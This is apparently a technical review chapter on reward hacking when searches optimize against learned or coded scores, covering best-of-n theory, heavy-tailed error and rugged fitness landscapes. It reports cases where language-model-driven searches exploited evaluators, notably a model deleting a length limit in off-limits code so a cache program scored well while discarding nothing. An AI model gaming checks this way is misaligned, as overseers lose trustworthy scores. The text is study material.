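In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) applied an evolutionary optimizer called GEPA to a language model's instructions instead of its responses. In environments with exploitable reward functions, the optimized instructions described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those descriptions reduced the unwanted behaviour and kept the legitimate gains. A search over responses produces no such description, so someone has to recognize the exploit by reading the response itself.

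### Loopholes in coded evaluators

Evolutionary searches also exploit scores computed by ordinary programs, as in the scheduling example in the previous section. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models repeatedly rewrite programs to raise a score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems and encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluators. Some evaluators tested a condition such as positivity only at selected points, although it had to hold everywhere. Others relied on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers, so the coded evaluator included a learned model's errors.

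In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One participant reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. Before each experiment, an AI critic checked the setup for known loopholes. It caught many common ones, but exploits still often emerged during the search. Bäuerle and colleagues do not report how many experiments were affected.

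Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. They evolved programs that decide what to discard from a language model's cache, the stored results of its earlier computations on a text. In the final test, a program had to discard 88% of the cache with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Two of the four runs in one experiment produced programs that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model with its full cache. Both programs had discarded nothing, because the language model editing them had deleted the few characters that cut the list of entries down to the permitted number. The evaluator did not check the list's length. With the missing characters restored, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

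Poudel and colleagues had already developed a better kind of program, which scored 84.6 on the same test, but none of those four runs found it. To find it, the search would have had to replace the signals that the starting program used to rank cache entries, whereas the exploit required only one small deletion.

A later, longer run with a revised starting program did reach the better kind of program by step 1,073, which scored 90.7 on the test used during the search. By step 1,264, a program with the same missing characters had taken first place with a score of 95.6, and the search did not keep the genuine solution. The language model had made this edit in a part of the code marked as off limits, but the software did not enforce the marking.

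A coded loophole like this one has an identifiable cause, and an exact check can close it. Here, the check counted the entries each program kept and rejected any program with the wrong number. Developers can rarely trace an error in a learned reward model to a single cause. Retraining the model may remove the error but may also introduce new ones elsewhere.

The score landscape around the exploits probably differs too. Deleting the characters raised the score in one jump, so an auditor sampling small edits to a working program would have had no warning unless the sample included that deletion. Reference-free COMET scores seem to have risen one strange word at a time, because a search that changed about one token per step raised them a long way. A sample of single-word edits would probably have included many that raised COMET and lowered UniTE. If that pattern is typical, landscape measurements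 should be more useful for learned scores than for coded ones. This is an inference from two cases, and neither study sampled edits this way.

### What the cases have in common

When a learned component failed, the search had usually reached inputs unlike those developers had trained or tested the component on. The score did not reveal the problem, which people found by checking a held-out metric, examining the results or trying them in the real environment.

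These cases cannot provide a general failure rate. Dharna and colleagues collected surprising stories, so searches that worked as intended are less likely to appear in their collection. Jon and Bojar report results for every sentence they tested, but they tested only one translation model and one language pair, with a search whose edits were not designed to keep the text fluent.

None of the studies measured the landscape before searching it, so their results don't show why one score was easier to exploit than another. Reference-free COMET may have had more exploits than the reference-based version, exploits closer to the starting translations, or exploits with larger basins. It may also have scored good translations too low for the search to select them over exploits. The counts of 142 and 57 are compatible with all of these explanations. Scoring 1,000 random single-word edits of the original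 candidates for each sentence, with both COMET and UniTE, could have distinguished between some of them using less than 1% of the search's budget.

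## What repeated sampling alone will find

Best-of-n is a useful baseline for other searches because it doesn't move from one response to a neighbouring one. It draws n responses independently from the base model (the language model before any search), so changing which responses are neighbours would not affect how often it returns each response, as long as their rewards, true quality and probabilities stayed the same. Its risk depends only on the joint distribution of reward and true quality under the base model, which an auditor can study by drawing samples and rating them.

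### The chance of drawing an exploit

Suppose exploits that outscore every good response have total probability p under the base model. All n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^n, so best-of-n returns an exploit with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this probability is 1.6% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000.

The table sets a benefit against this risk. It assumes that another 5% of responses are excellent and outscore everything except the exploits.

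| n | Returns an exploit | Returns an excellent response | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 55% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 90% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 8.21 |

In this toy calculation, more draws help until exploits become likely to appear in the pool. The last column gives log n − (n − 1)/n, which is the divergence from the base model when no two responses tie and an upper bound on it otherwise. This value depends only on n, so it is the same for a good reward model and a bad one.

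In practice p varies between prompts. An average of 0.001 could mean that p is 0.1 on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest. At n = 1,000, best-of-n would then almost always return an exploit on that 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

Ruling out small values of p also takes many samples. Keeping the risk on a prompt below 1% at n = 1,000 requires p to be below about 0.00001. An auditor would need about 300,000 samples with no exploits to support that claim with 95% confidence.

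With any reward model, best-of-n can return a response only if at least one of the n draws produced it. The chance that it returns a given response is therefore at most n times the chance that the base model generates it in one draw. If the base model generates an exploit with probability one in a trillion, best-of-n with n = 1,000 returns it with probability below one in a billion.

### Why only the ranking matters

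Best-of-n only compares rewards for responses to the same prompt, so an error that preserves their ranking, such as Wahi's constant error, does no harm. If responses with true qualities of 1, 2 and 3 receive rewards of 1, 10 and 1,000, best-of-n still chooses the best response, even though its reward is off by 997. But an error of only 0.1 does harm if it ranks a bad response above a good one.

A reward model can also make many ranking mistakes without making best-of-n worse. Let q be a response's rank by reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(q) be the average true quality at that rank. The expected quality of the response that best-of-n returns is

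V(n) = ∫ Q(q) · n·q^(n−1) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

The weight n·q^(n−1) moves towards the top ranks as n grows. At n = 64, 47% of it falls on the top 1% of ranks, so a reward model's average accuracy on a benchmark is weak evidence of how it will perform in a large search.

Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) has no more turning points than Q. If average quality never falls as rank rises, extra draws never lower V(n). They also prove that changing Q only in the top fraction δ of ranks changes V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the full range of quality. At n = 16, a change confined to the top 0.1% of ranks can therefore move V(n) by at most 1.6% of that range, so a fault there would barely show up in a pilot test with 16 draws but could dominate at n = 1,000.

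### Gao and colleagues' curve

The best-known description of best-of-n overoptimization is the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, and find that

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), so the curve peaks there at a height of α²/(4β). One caption in their paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the location of the peak, not its height. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and so later and higher peaks.

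With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws. It returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million draws. If the curve holds, overoptimization by best-of-n is gradual, because each step in d requires many times more draws.

The curve averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave very differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues' search returned "A sponge" at n = 10, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it returned a sentence about tornadoes that scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 one about potholes that scored 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole sentence above the correct answer, so it has errors of its own.

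Later experiments show that performance need not fall at practical values of n. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically supported fall for any of the eight pairings of reward model and benchmark. When they were given only the answer, accuracy for one reward model on one benchmark peaked at n = 4 and then dropped by 6 percentage points by n = 256. In public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, falls were rare and all occurred in code generation. That data had only 32 responses per prompt, so falls at larger n remain possible.

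Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used a different reward model and found that accuracy on GSM8K, one of the same mathematics benchmarks, did rise and then fall with several base models. The task alone therefore does not determine whether quality falls.

### Four regimes

Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem that limits the possible shapes. It covers any search with an adjustable strength, such as n, under three conditions:

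- Strengthening the search must shift probability towards higher rewards in a strict sense: the ratio of the stronger search's density to the weaker one's must rise with reward.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to strength must be continuous and strictly increasing in reward.
- True quality must be bounded and non-negative.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. Under the theorem's conditions, expected quality changes direction at most once, which leaves four regimes: steady gain, rise then fall, fall then rise, and immediate decline.

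The theorem is too broad as printed. If Q(q) = q − q^10 + q^1000, which is bounded and never negative, then V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 1000). V(n) rises to 0.52 at n = 3, falls to 0.17 around n = 90, then climbs towards 1. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

Gui and colleagues' theorem supplies the missing condition, which is that Q itself changes direction at most once. Under that condition, the four regimes are the only ones possible, and the table follows from the formula for V(n).

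| Regime | Correlation between quality and reward rank, over all responses | Average quality approaching the top rank |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Positive | Rising |
| Rise then fall | Positive | Falling |
| Fall then rise | Negative | Rising |
| Immediate decline | Negative | Falling |

The correlation between quality and rank determines whether a second draw helps, since V(2) − V(1) is twice their covariance. The top ranks determine what happens at large n. Khalaf and colleagues use the slope of Q at the lowest rank instead of the correlation, but this slope can give the wrong prediction. If quality rose over only the lowest tenth of ranks and then fell, their rule would predict that expected quality rises with n before falling, when it would actually decline from the second draw onwards.

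An auditor can estimate the correlation from a few hundred rated responses. Estimating the trend among the highest-scoring responses takes far more ratings, because a pool of 1,000 contains only ten responses from the top 1%. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n, needs the same ratings of true quality.

### Heavy and light tails

Results at the top ranks depend largely on how often the reward model makes very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems about responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. Selecting responses by threshold closely resembles best-of-n selection. Both theorems assume that the reward error is independent of true quality.

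- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the threshold eventually brings expected quality back to the base model's average. The search gains nothing.
- If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

A very high reward can come from high quality, a large error or some of both, and the tails of their distributions determine which explanation is most likely. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error follows the same distribution, a response with a reward of 10 has an expected quality of 5, and one with a reward of 20 has an expected quality of 10. If the error instead follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed case, the expected qualities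 are about 0.4 and 0.2. The higher reward then indicates lower expected quality, because a huge error is more likely than exceptional quality.

Gui and colleagues prove that when quality has an upper limit, as correctness does, and the error is independent, the outcome of best-of-n depends on the error's tails. With normal error, quality approaches its maximum as n grows. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the average. With Laplace error, whose tails shrink exactly exponentially, it levels off in between. For example, if 30% of responses are correct, a correct answer adds 1 point to the reward, and the Laplace error has a scale of 1, accuracy does not exceed 54% at any n.

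Kwa and colleagues' main result is that when a policy is trained with a penalty on KL divergence, heavy-tailed error can let it earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and no gain in quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids this extreme for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, because its expected reward grows no faster than a power of log n. Even so, expected quality can still fall back to the average.

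Independence is a strong assumption because it rules out cases where best-of-n does worse on average than a single draw. If error is independent of quality, a better response always has at least as good a chance of being selected as a worse one. Best-of-n can do worse on average only if the reward model overrates bad responses more often or by larger amounts than good ones.

That can happen without heavy tails. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed rewards, and correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones the larger standard deviation. Accuracy then rises at first, because of the means, and eventually falls to zero, because of the spreads.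 The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

When the means are 1 point apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. A modest error in estimating the spread can therefore change the predicted n* by a factor of about 400. The formula is also only a leading-order approximation, and accuracy does not peak exactly at n*.

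An apparent conflict in the evidence probably arises because a reward model's error can depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed error. Light-tailed error that was independent of quality would not produce the falls that Gao and colleagues observed, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on quality. Logged rewards are enough to check for heavy-tailed rewards, but measuring this dependence requires ratings of true quality.

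Repeated sampling can find a reward model's exploits even when the model's average error is low. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study a search that samples n responses, discards those a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward among the rest. They prove that if the unsafe responses that pass the filter have a heavier upper tail of rewards than the safe ones, the probability of returning an unsafe response approaches 100% as n grows. This holds even if such responses are extremely rare and both the filter and the reward model have tiny average errors. For example, if 1% of all responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the search returns one of them at least 63% of the time at n = 100 and at least 99% of the time at n = 500.

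### Coverage

The base model must also write good responses often enough for search to find them. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, C, which compares the base model with an ideal policy that gives high-quality responses. A lower C means better coverage. If the ideal policy always gives one particular response and the base model writes it with probability 1%, C is 100.

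Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the base model's responses, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy by at most

C·log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because good responses become more likely to appear in the pool. The second grows because the average error can be small even when errors on rare responses are large. An error of ε√n on a response that appears once in n draws on average adds only ε² to the mean squared error, but n draws have a good chance of including that response. With ε = 0.05, the second term is 0.2 at n = 16 and reaches 1, the whole range of quality, at n = 400, beyond which the bound guarantees nothing.

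Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall below ε√C/4. Halving ε halves this limit but reduces the best guarantee for best-of-n by only about 37%, ignoring logarithmic factors. Best-of-n can match the limit's dependence on ε under the stricter condition that the ideal policy never makes a response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the base model does.

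These results assume the worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. They show that a good average score on a validation set doesn't guarantee that a large search is safe, but they don't predict how a particular reward model will behave. An auditor with a rated pool of responses can learn more by estimating Q directly.

### Responses that sampling cannot reach

These results all assume independent draws from the base model. Wachi and colleagues exclude tree search and other stepwise methods. The theory also does not cover evolutionary search or simulated annealing, because they do not sample independently. Best-of-n returns any given response at most n times as often as the base model writes it, but this guarantee does not apply to a search that edits responses.

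Besides sampling, Kwa and colleagues ran a search that used the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. After 1,000 iterations, its best sequence scored 2.24, a modest gain over the average of 0.33 for the base model's responses. The base model's log probability for that sequence was about −1,340 nats, so finding it by sampling would take around 10^582 draws, which is not feasible. Searches that rewrite responses with a language model can also end up far from anything the base model would write in one attempt.

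A local search such as hill climbing can find exploits that repeated sampling would almost never produce, because it keeps partial progress. Suppose an exploit requires ten separate changes to an ordinary response, each with an independent probability of 1% under the base model. Sampling would need about 10^20 draws to produce all ten together. If each proposed edit has a 1% chance of making the next change, and every change raises the reward, hill climbing needs about 100 proposals per change, or 1,000 in total. Finding no exploit in 300,000 samples would therefore be almost no evidence that hill climbing would fail to find one. But if the reward rises only when all ten changes are present, it can't guide hill climbing through the earlier changes, and the search loses most of its advantage over sampling.

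## Ruggedness and interacting changes

Hill climbing has an advantage over repeated sampling only if each change on the way to an exploit raises the reward by itself. Whether it does depends on epistasis, the way changes interact in their effect on a score. Biologists have classified the ways two mutations can interact and worked out how these interactions shape a landscape. Their theorems apply to any score, including a reward model's, but their measurements come from genes and proteins.

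### Four ways for two changes to combine

Suppose a search can make two changes, A and B, in either order. The scores in this table are invented.

| Type of epistasis | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Effect of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (additive) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | A adds 1 and B adds 2, in either order |
| Magnitude | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Each change helps more beside the other, and neither ever hurts |
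| Sign | 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 | B hurts alone but helps after A, and A always helps |
| Reciprocal sign | 0 | −1 | −2 | 3 | Each change hurts alone and helps beside the other |

Only the last row has two peaks, "neither" and "both", and a hill climber that starts at "neither" stays there. In the sign row it can still reach "both" if it makes change A first.

Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, review two theorems. Several peaks can occur only where some pair of changes shows reciprocal sign epistasis, and m peaks require at least m − 1 such instances. But a landscape can contain reciprocal sign epistasis and still have a single peak, because a third change may provide another uphill route.

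In the egg example, reciprocal sign epistasis comes from the reward error, although the error landscape has none of its own.

| Landscape | Effect of adding an apology (to a vague answer / to a definite time) | Effect of naming a time (without an apology / with one) | Type of epistasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality u | −1 / −1 | +5 / +5 | None |
| Reward error e | +6 / 0 | −1 / −7 | Magnitude |
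| Reward r | +5 / −1 | +4 / −2 | Reciprocal sign |

Even an auditor who knew that u and e were each easy to climb could therefore not conclude that r is.

### The NK model

Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, began a theory of uphill walks. Two years later Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, presented the model that theorists still use when they want to adjust ruggedness. A candidate is a string of N sites, each in state 0 or 1. For a response, one site might record whether it apologizes and another whether it names a time. The score is the average of N contributions, one for each site:

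f(x) = (1/N) Σ f_i(x_i; x_i1, …, x_iK).

Contribution i depends on the state of site i and the states of K other sites. The modeller draws one random number for each combination of those K + 1 states and keeps it fixed. A move flips one site.

*From Royal Road To Epistatic Road For Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (Defoin Platel, Verel and colleagues, 2007) lists the main properties. With K = 0, each site has a better state regardless of the others, so there is one peak, and a climber reaches it in N/2 steps on average. With K = N − 1, every flip redraws every contribution, so the scores of neighbours are unrelated. A candidate is a peak if it beats all N of its neighbours, which happens in this case with probability 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks is therefore 2^N/(N + 1), or about 93 for N = 10 and about 50,000 for N = 20.

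Flipping a site changes its own contribution and those of the sites that depend on it, which is K + 1 of the N contributions on average. The rest stay the same, so the correlation between neighbours is 1 − (K + 1)/N. Campos, Adami and Wilke's *Optimal adaptive performance and delocalization in NK fitness landscapes* gives (N − K)/N, which doesn't count the flipped site's own contribution among those that change. At K = N − 1 that formula gives 1/N, but the true correlation is zero.

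Ghafari and colleagues use a different statistic, γ, which is the correlation between the effect of a change before and after some other change. It is 1 on an additive landscape and 0 on a fully random one. In the NK model it equals 1 − K/(N − 1), because a contribution that depends on one site also depends on a given second site with probability K/(N − 1). They prove that on landscapes with normally distributed scores and no special sites, the expected number of peaks depends only on N and γ:

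2^N ∫ φ(x) Φ(x√((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)))^N dx,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

The formula needs the condition about special sites. Krug and Oros (2023), in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, give the number of peaks when sites interact only within separate blocks. For N = 20, there are about 18 peaks at K = 1 and 8,700 at K = 9, while the formula for landscapes without blocks gives about 12 and 5,400. Concentrating the interactions in a few sites has a much larger effect. Ghafari and colleagues find that the number of peaks then falls sharply, even if average epistasis stays the same.

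Text probably has some of this concentration. Deleting a "not", or a premise that later sentences rely on, changes the effects of many other edits, while changing a greeting hardly alters them. If so, predicting the number of peaks from average epistasis would tend to overestimate it for text. This is an inference, as nobody appears to have tested the formula on a reward model.

### Two landscapes added together

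In a toy calculation, true quality u and reward error e are independent NK landscapes on the same 20 sites. They are scaled so that the reward has a variance of 1, with 0.8 from quality and 0.2 from error. Quality is smooth, with K = 1 and a neighbour correlation of 0.9, while error is rugged, with K = 9 and a neighbour correlation of 0.5.

If a landscape has variance V and neighbour correlation ρ, two neighbouring scores each have variance V and their covariance is ρV. The difference between them therefore has variance 2V(1 − ρ). For one move this gives

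- quality: 2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.16
- error: 2 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.20.

Error causes a fifth of the variation in reward between unrelated responses but more than half of the variation between neighbours. When a move from a typical response raises the reward by 1 point, quality rises by an expected 0.16/(0.16 + 0.20), or 0.44 points. Among independent samples, a response that scores 1 point above average is better than average by an expected 0.8 points. The first step of a local search therefore improves quality by little more than half as much as best-of-n does for the same gain in reward.

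The 0.44 figure is for a single random move. A search that scores all 20 neighbours and takes the best gains about 0.50 per point. Part of the starting response's error affects all 20 comparisons alike, so it doesn't change which neighbour the search picks.

Swapping the two values of K makes quality rugged and error smooth. The variances become 0.80 for quality and 0.04 for error. Error then causes about 5% of a step's variance, or 2.4% if error has K = 0.

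| | Rugged error | Smooth error |
|---|---|---|
| K for quality and for error | 1 and 9 | 9 and 1 |
| Variance of a one-move change in quality and in error | 0.16 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.04 |
| Quality gained per point of reward, first random move | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Neighbour correlation of the reward | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Expected peaks in quality alone | 12 | 5,400 |
| Expected peaks in the reward | 1,100 | 4,700 |

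The peak counts come from Ghafari and colleagues' formula. In the first column, an error with a fifth of the variance turns a quality landscape with about 12 peaks into a reward landscape with about 1,100.

An auditor who can compute only the reward r can measure its neighbour correlation and perhaps count its peaks. By both measures the landscape with rugged error looks smoother, yet it gives the worse return in quality for the first step. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the ruggedness of the reward alone how much of a local search's gain is error. That requires separate neighbour correlations for u and e, which means measuring quality on some pairs of neighbouring responses.

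### After the first step

Ruggedness also affects whether error builds up during the search. On average, a random move preserves 90% of a response's lead over the mean on a smooth landscape and 50% on a rugged one. Gains in error therefore build up when error is smooth. When it is rugged, most of the error gained in one step disappears within a few moves unless the search keeps selecting for more of it, while gains in quality build up.

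Simulated annealing at a fixed temperature T eventually visits each response in proportion to exp(r/T), whichever moves it uses, provided it is as likely to propose each move as its reverse. As long as T is high enough for the normal approximation to hold, the long-run gain in reward is 80% quality and 20% error in both columns of the table. Error's share falls from 56% to reach that level when error is rugged and rises from 5% when it is smooth. A short test of a search could therefore overstate error's long-run share when error is rugged and understate it when error is smooth.

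Length is a plausible example of smooth error, if each extra sentence raises the score slightly regardless of the rest of the response. Suppose error has K = 0 and all 20 sites matter equally. Each favourable flip then adds 0.2 to the reward, while one move typically changes rugged quality by about 0.9 in either direction. At the start of a search, these much larger changes in quality would obscure the effect of length.

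In the toy landscape, the damage from smooth error is limited because every flip also affects quality. Near a quality peak, most flips lower quality by more than the error raises the reward, and a hill climber stops. A search over text can also make moves that barely affect quality, such as adding a nearly irrelevant sentence, and these still raise the reward after quality has stalled. Twenty padding sentences worth 0.2 each would add 4 points, which is four standard deviations of the original reward. Something similar may have happened in Jon and Bojar's genetic search against reference-free COMET, though they did not measure how smooth the error was.

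### Where the calculation fails

The calculation treats u and e as independent, but in the egg example both moves from the vague answer change quality and error in opposite directions. If the one-move changes in quality and error had a correlation of −0.5 in the rugged-error case, the gain in quality per point of reward would fall from 0.44 to 0.39. If the correlation were below about −0.89, a move that raised the reward would lower quality on average. A positive correlation would help the search.

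It also predicts quality from reward with a straight line, which is exact only for normal distributions. With heavy-tailed error, the largest jumps in reward would be mostly error even if the average slope were 0.44.

A third assumption is that the search proposes random flips from a random starting point. MEMETRON instead prompts a language model to propose improved rewrites. If the model often succeeds, its proposals start with a quality advantage that the formula leaves out. An auditor can allow for this by measuring changes in u and e on the search's actual proposals.

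The most serious failure comes late in a search. An NK landscape has the same statistics everywhere, but a learned model is usually less accurate far from its training data. Sinai, Slocum and colleagues (2020), in *AdaLead*, study evolutionary search for DNA, RNA and protein sequences, with a learned model screening candidates before the laboratory tests them. To simulate such a model they use

α^d × (true score) + (1 − α^d) × noise,

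where d is the number of changes separating a candidate from the nearest sequence already measured. With α = 0.9, the true score has a weight of 90% after one change and 35% after ten. They report that this imitates trained models well.

If a reward model degrades in the same way, the error variance of 0.20 per move grows as the search proceeds, and measurements near the starting responses do not reveal this growth. The contrast between ordinary and optimized solutions in Tiwari and colleagues' rephrasing tests suggests that this can happen. The 0.44 is therefore best read as a forecast for only the first few steps. Sinai and colleagues take new laboratory measurements after each batch, which resets d, whereas a search at inference time normally runs to the end against a fixed reward model.

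### Steep peaks

After a search returns a response, scoring its neighbours takes little compute. In the toy calculation, the average drop in reward from a response to its neighbours, D, helps predict the response's quality. When error is rugged, a response with reward r has an expected quality of 1.13r − 1.85D. The neighbours of a response with a reward of 2 typically average 0.36 lower, which gives an expected quality of 1.6. If they average 0.72 lower, the expected quality falls to 0.93, because a steep peak is more likely to consist of error.

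When error is smooth, the relationship reverses, and a steeper peak implies higher quality. Expected quality is then 0.22r + 1.37D, where r is the reward and D is the drop. For a response with a reward of 2, a typical drop of 0.84 again implies a quality of 1.6, and a drop of 1.2 implies 2.1. Kim and Sim's results on sharpness would fit rugged error, but they come from images and are weak evidence about text. An auditor needs to know whether error or quality is more rugged before treating a steep peak as a warning.

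### Traps and nearby peaks

Ruggedness can protect against a distant exploit by stopping the search early. Kauffman and Levin argue heuristically that on a fully random landscape, a climber that takes any improving move stops after about log2 N steps. For N = 20 that is about four steps, compared with ten on an additive landscape, so the climber would usually stop before reaching an exploit ten changes away.

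The same ruggedness creates peaks close to the start. In the toy calculation, nearly all of the 1,100 peaks in the reward exist only because of error. A climber that stops at one of them returns a response somewhat worse than its score implies, and may have missed better responses nearby. This is a milder failure than a distant exploit with an enormous score, but it could affect many more prompts.

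How much protection a local peak gives depends on the search method. Campos and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 strings on NK landscapes with N = 32 and K = 8, using mutation and selection but no recombination. When the mutation rate exceeded about 1 in 10,000 per site, both the average and the best score in the population ended above the average height of the peaks that single climbers reached. The populations had crossed valleys that would have stopped a single climber. The best scores came at a rate of about 1 in 200, just below the rate at which a population drifts away from the peak it occupies. A test with hill climbing would therefore understate how far an evolutionary search can get on the same landscape.

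Experiments by Defoin Platel and colleagues give another reason to test with a search close to the real one. They ran an evolutionary algorithm on NK landscapes combined with neutrality. The length of uphill walks correlated at 0.71 with how much of the solution the algorithm found, while their measure from random walks, which ignore the score, had no apparent relation to it. Neutral moves kept neighbouring scores highly correlated even where there were many peaks.

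### Many peaks can still be easy to climb

A landscape can have many peaks and still have high ones that are easy to reach. The best-known example is the protein landscape in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023). Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues edited nine DNA letters in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli*, producing nearly all of the 262,144 possible variants, and measured how well bacteria with each variant grew in the presence of an antibiotic that targets the gene's product.

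The landscape has 514 peaks. Krug and Oros calculate that random scores would have produced about 644 among the same functional variants, so by this measure the landscape is almost as rugged as a random one. Only 74 of the peaks, or 14%, have high fitness. Yet when Papkou and colleagues simulated a million uphill walks from random variants, 76.5% ended at one of those 74, after an average of under six steps.

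The high peaks are easy to find because many uphill paths lead to them. The median high peak has an uphill path from 69% of the variants in the landscape, while the median low peak has one from only 28 variants. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares the highest peaks to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn. Papkou and colleagues call the set of variants with an uphill path to a peak its basin. This is broader than the basin of a particular search, because one variant can belong to the basins of many peaks. Almost half of the variants have uphill paths to all 74 high peaks.

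Simple measures of epistasis would not have predicted this. Papkou and colleagues found reciprocal sign epistasis in 12.5% of pairs of mutations, within the 8% to 22% range found on other fully measured landscapes. They note that the NK model predicts much poorer access to the high peaks of such a rugged landscape.

If a reward landscape had this shape, its many local optima would do little to stop a search from finding exploits. Higher peaks in the protein landscape also tended to have larger basins, with a rank correlation of 0.61. The highest peaks on a reward landscape may be exploits, in which case the same pattern would make the most overrated responses the easiest to reach. A thousand simulated walks from the same protein variant reached about 30 different high peaks on average, so individual runs on a similar reward landscape would be hard to predict. A few trial runs could then show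 how high a search's rewards will get without showing whether the next run will return an exploit or a good response.

This is one short stretch of one gene, and Papkou and colleagues caution that the choice of stretch can affect the result. In the one they chose, a single change can matter a great deal, and most variants don't work at all. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reviews laboratory evidence and also concludes that ruggedness can coexist with broad accessibility. Krug and Oros describe an exception, a landscape for the 15 mutations that separate the original coronavirus spike protein from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. The mutations can occur in about 1.3 trillion orders, and no order raises the measured binding affinity at every step.

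Theoretical results also show no simple relationship between ruggedness and access. Krug and Oros show that on common NK landscapes with fixed K, the chance that any uphill path connects the highest peak with the candidate most unlike it shrinks exponentially as N grows. A fully random landscape is more rugged, yet when strings are long, it does have uphill paths between opposite candidates whose scores rank far enough apart. With two options per site, the gap must exceed 88% of the ranking from lowest to highest.

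That threshold falls quickly as the number of options per site grows. It is 51% with four options and roughly (ln a)/a when the number of options, a, is large. For single-token replacements from a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula gives about 0.01%. Even if a reward model's scores were random, there would be uphill paths between almost any low-scoring long text and almost any higher-scoring one. The typical path would be long, about 11 or 12 replacements per token, and a search would have to find it among millions of alternatives at each step. The calculation extends a theorem about random landscapes to text, and real rewards are far from random. But it undermines the assumption that ruggedness alone prevents a search from reaching exploits, particularly when the search has a very large set of moves.

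## Deception, valleys and plateaus

On a deceptive landscape, uphill moves lead away from the candidate one wants to reach. Counting peaks does not reveal this. The term implies no intent to mislead. It comes from David Goldberg's 1987 work on genetic algorithms, evolutionary searches that build new candidates from parts of old ones. By Goldberg's definition, as summarized in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), a problem is deceptive if combining small parts that score well does not lead to the best candidate.

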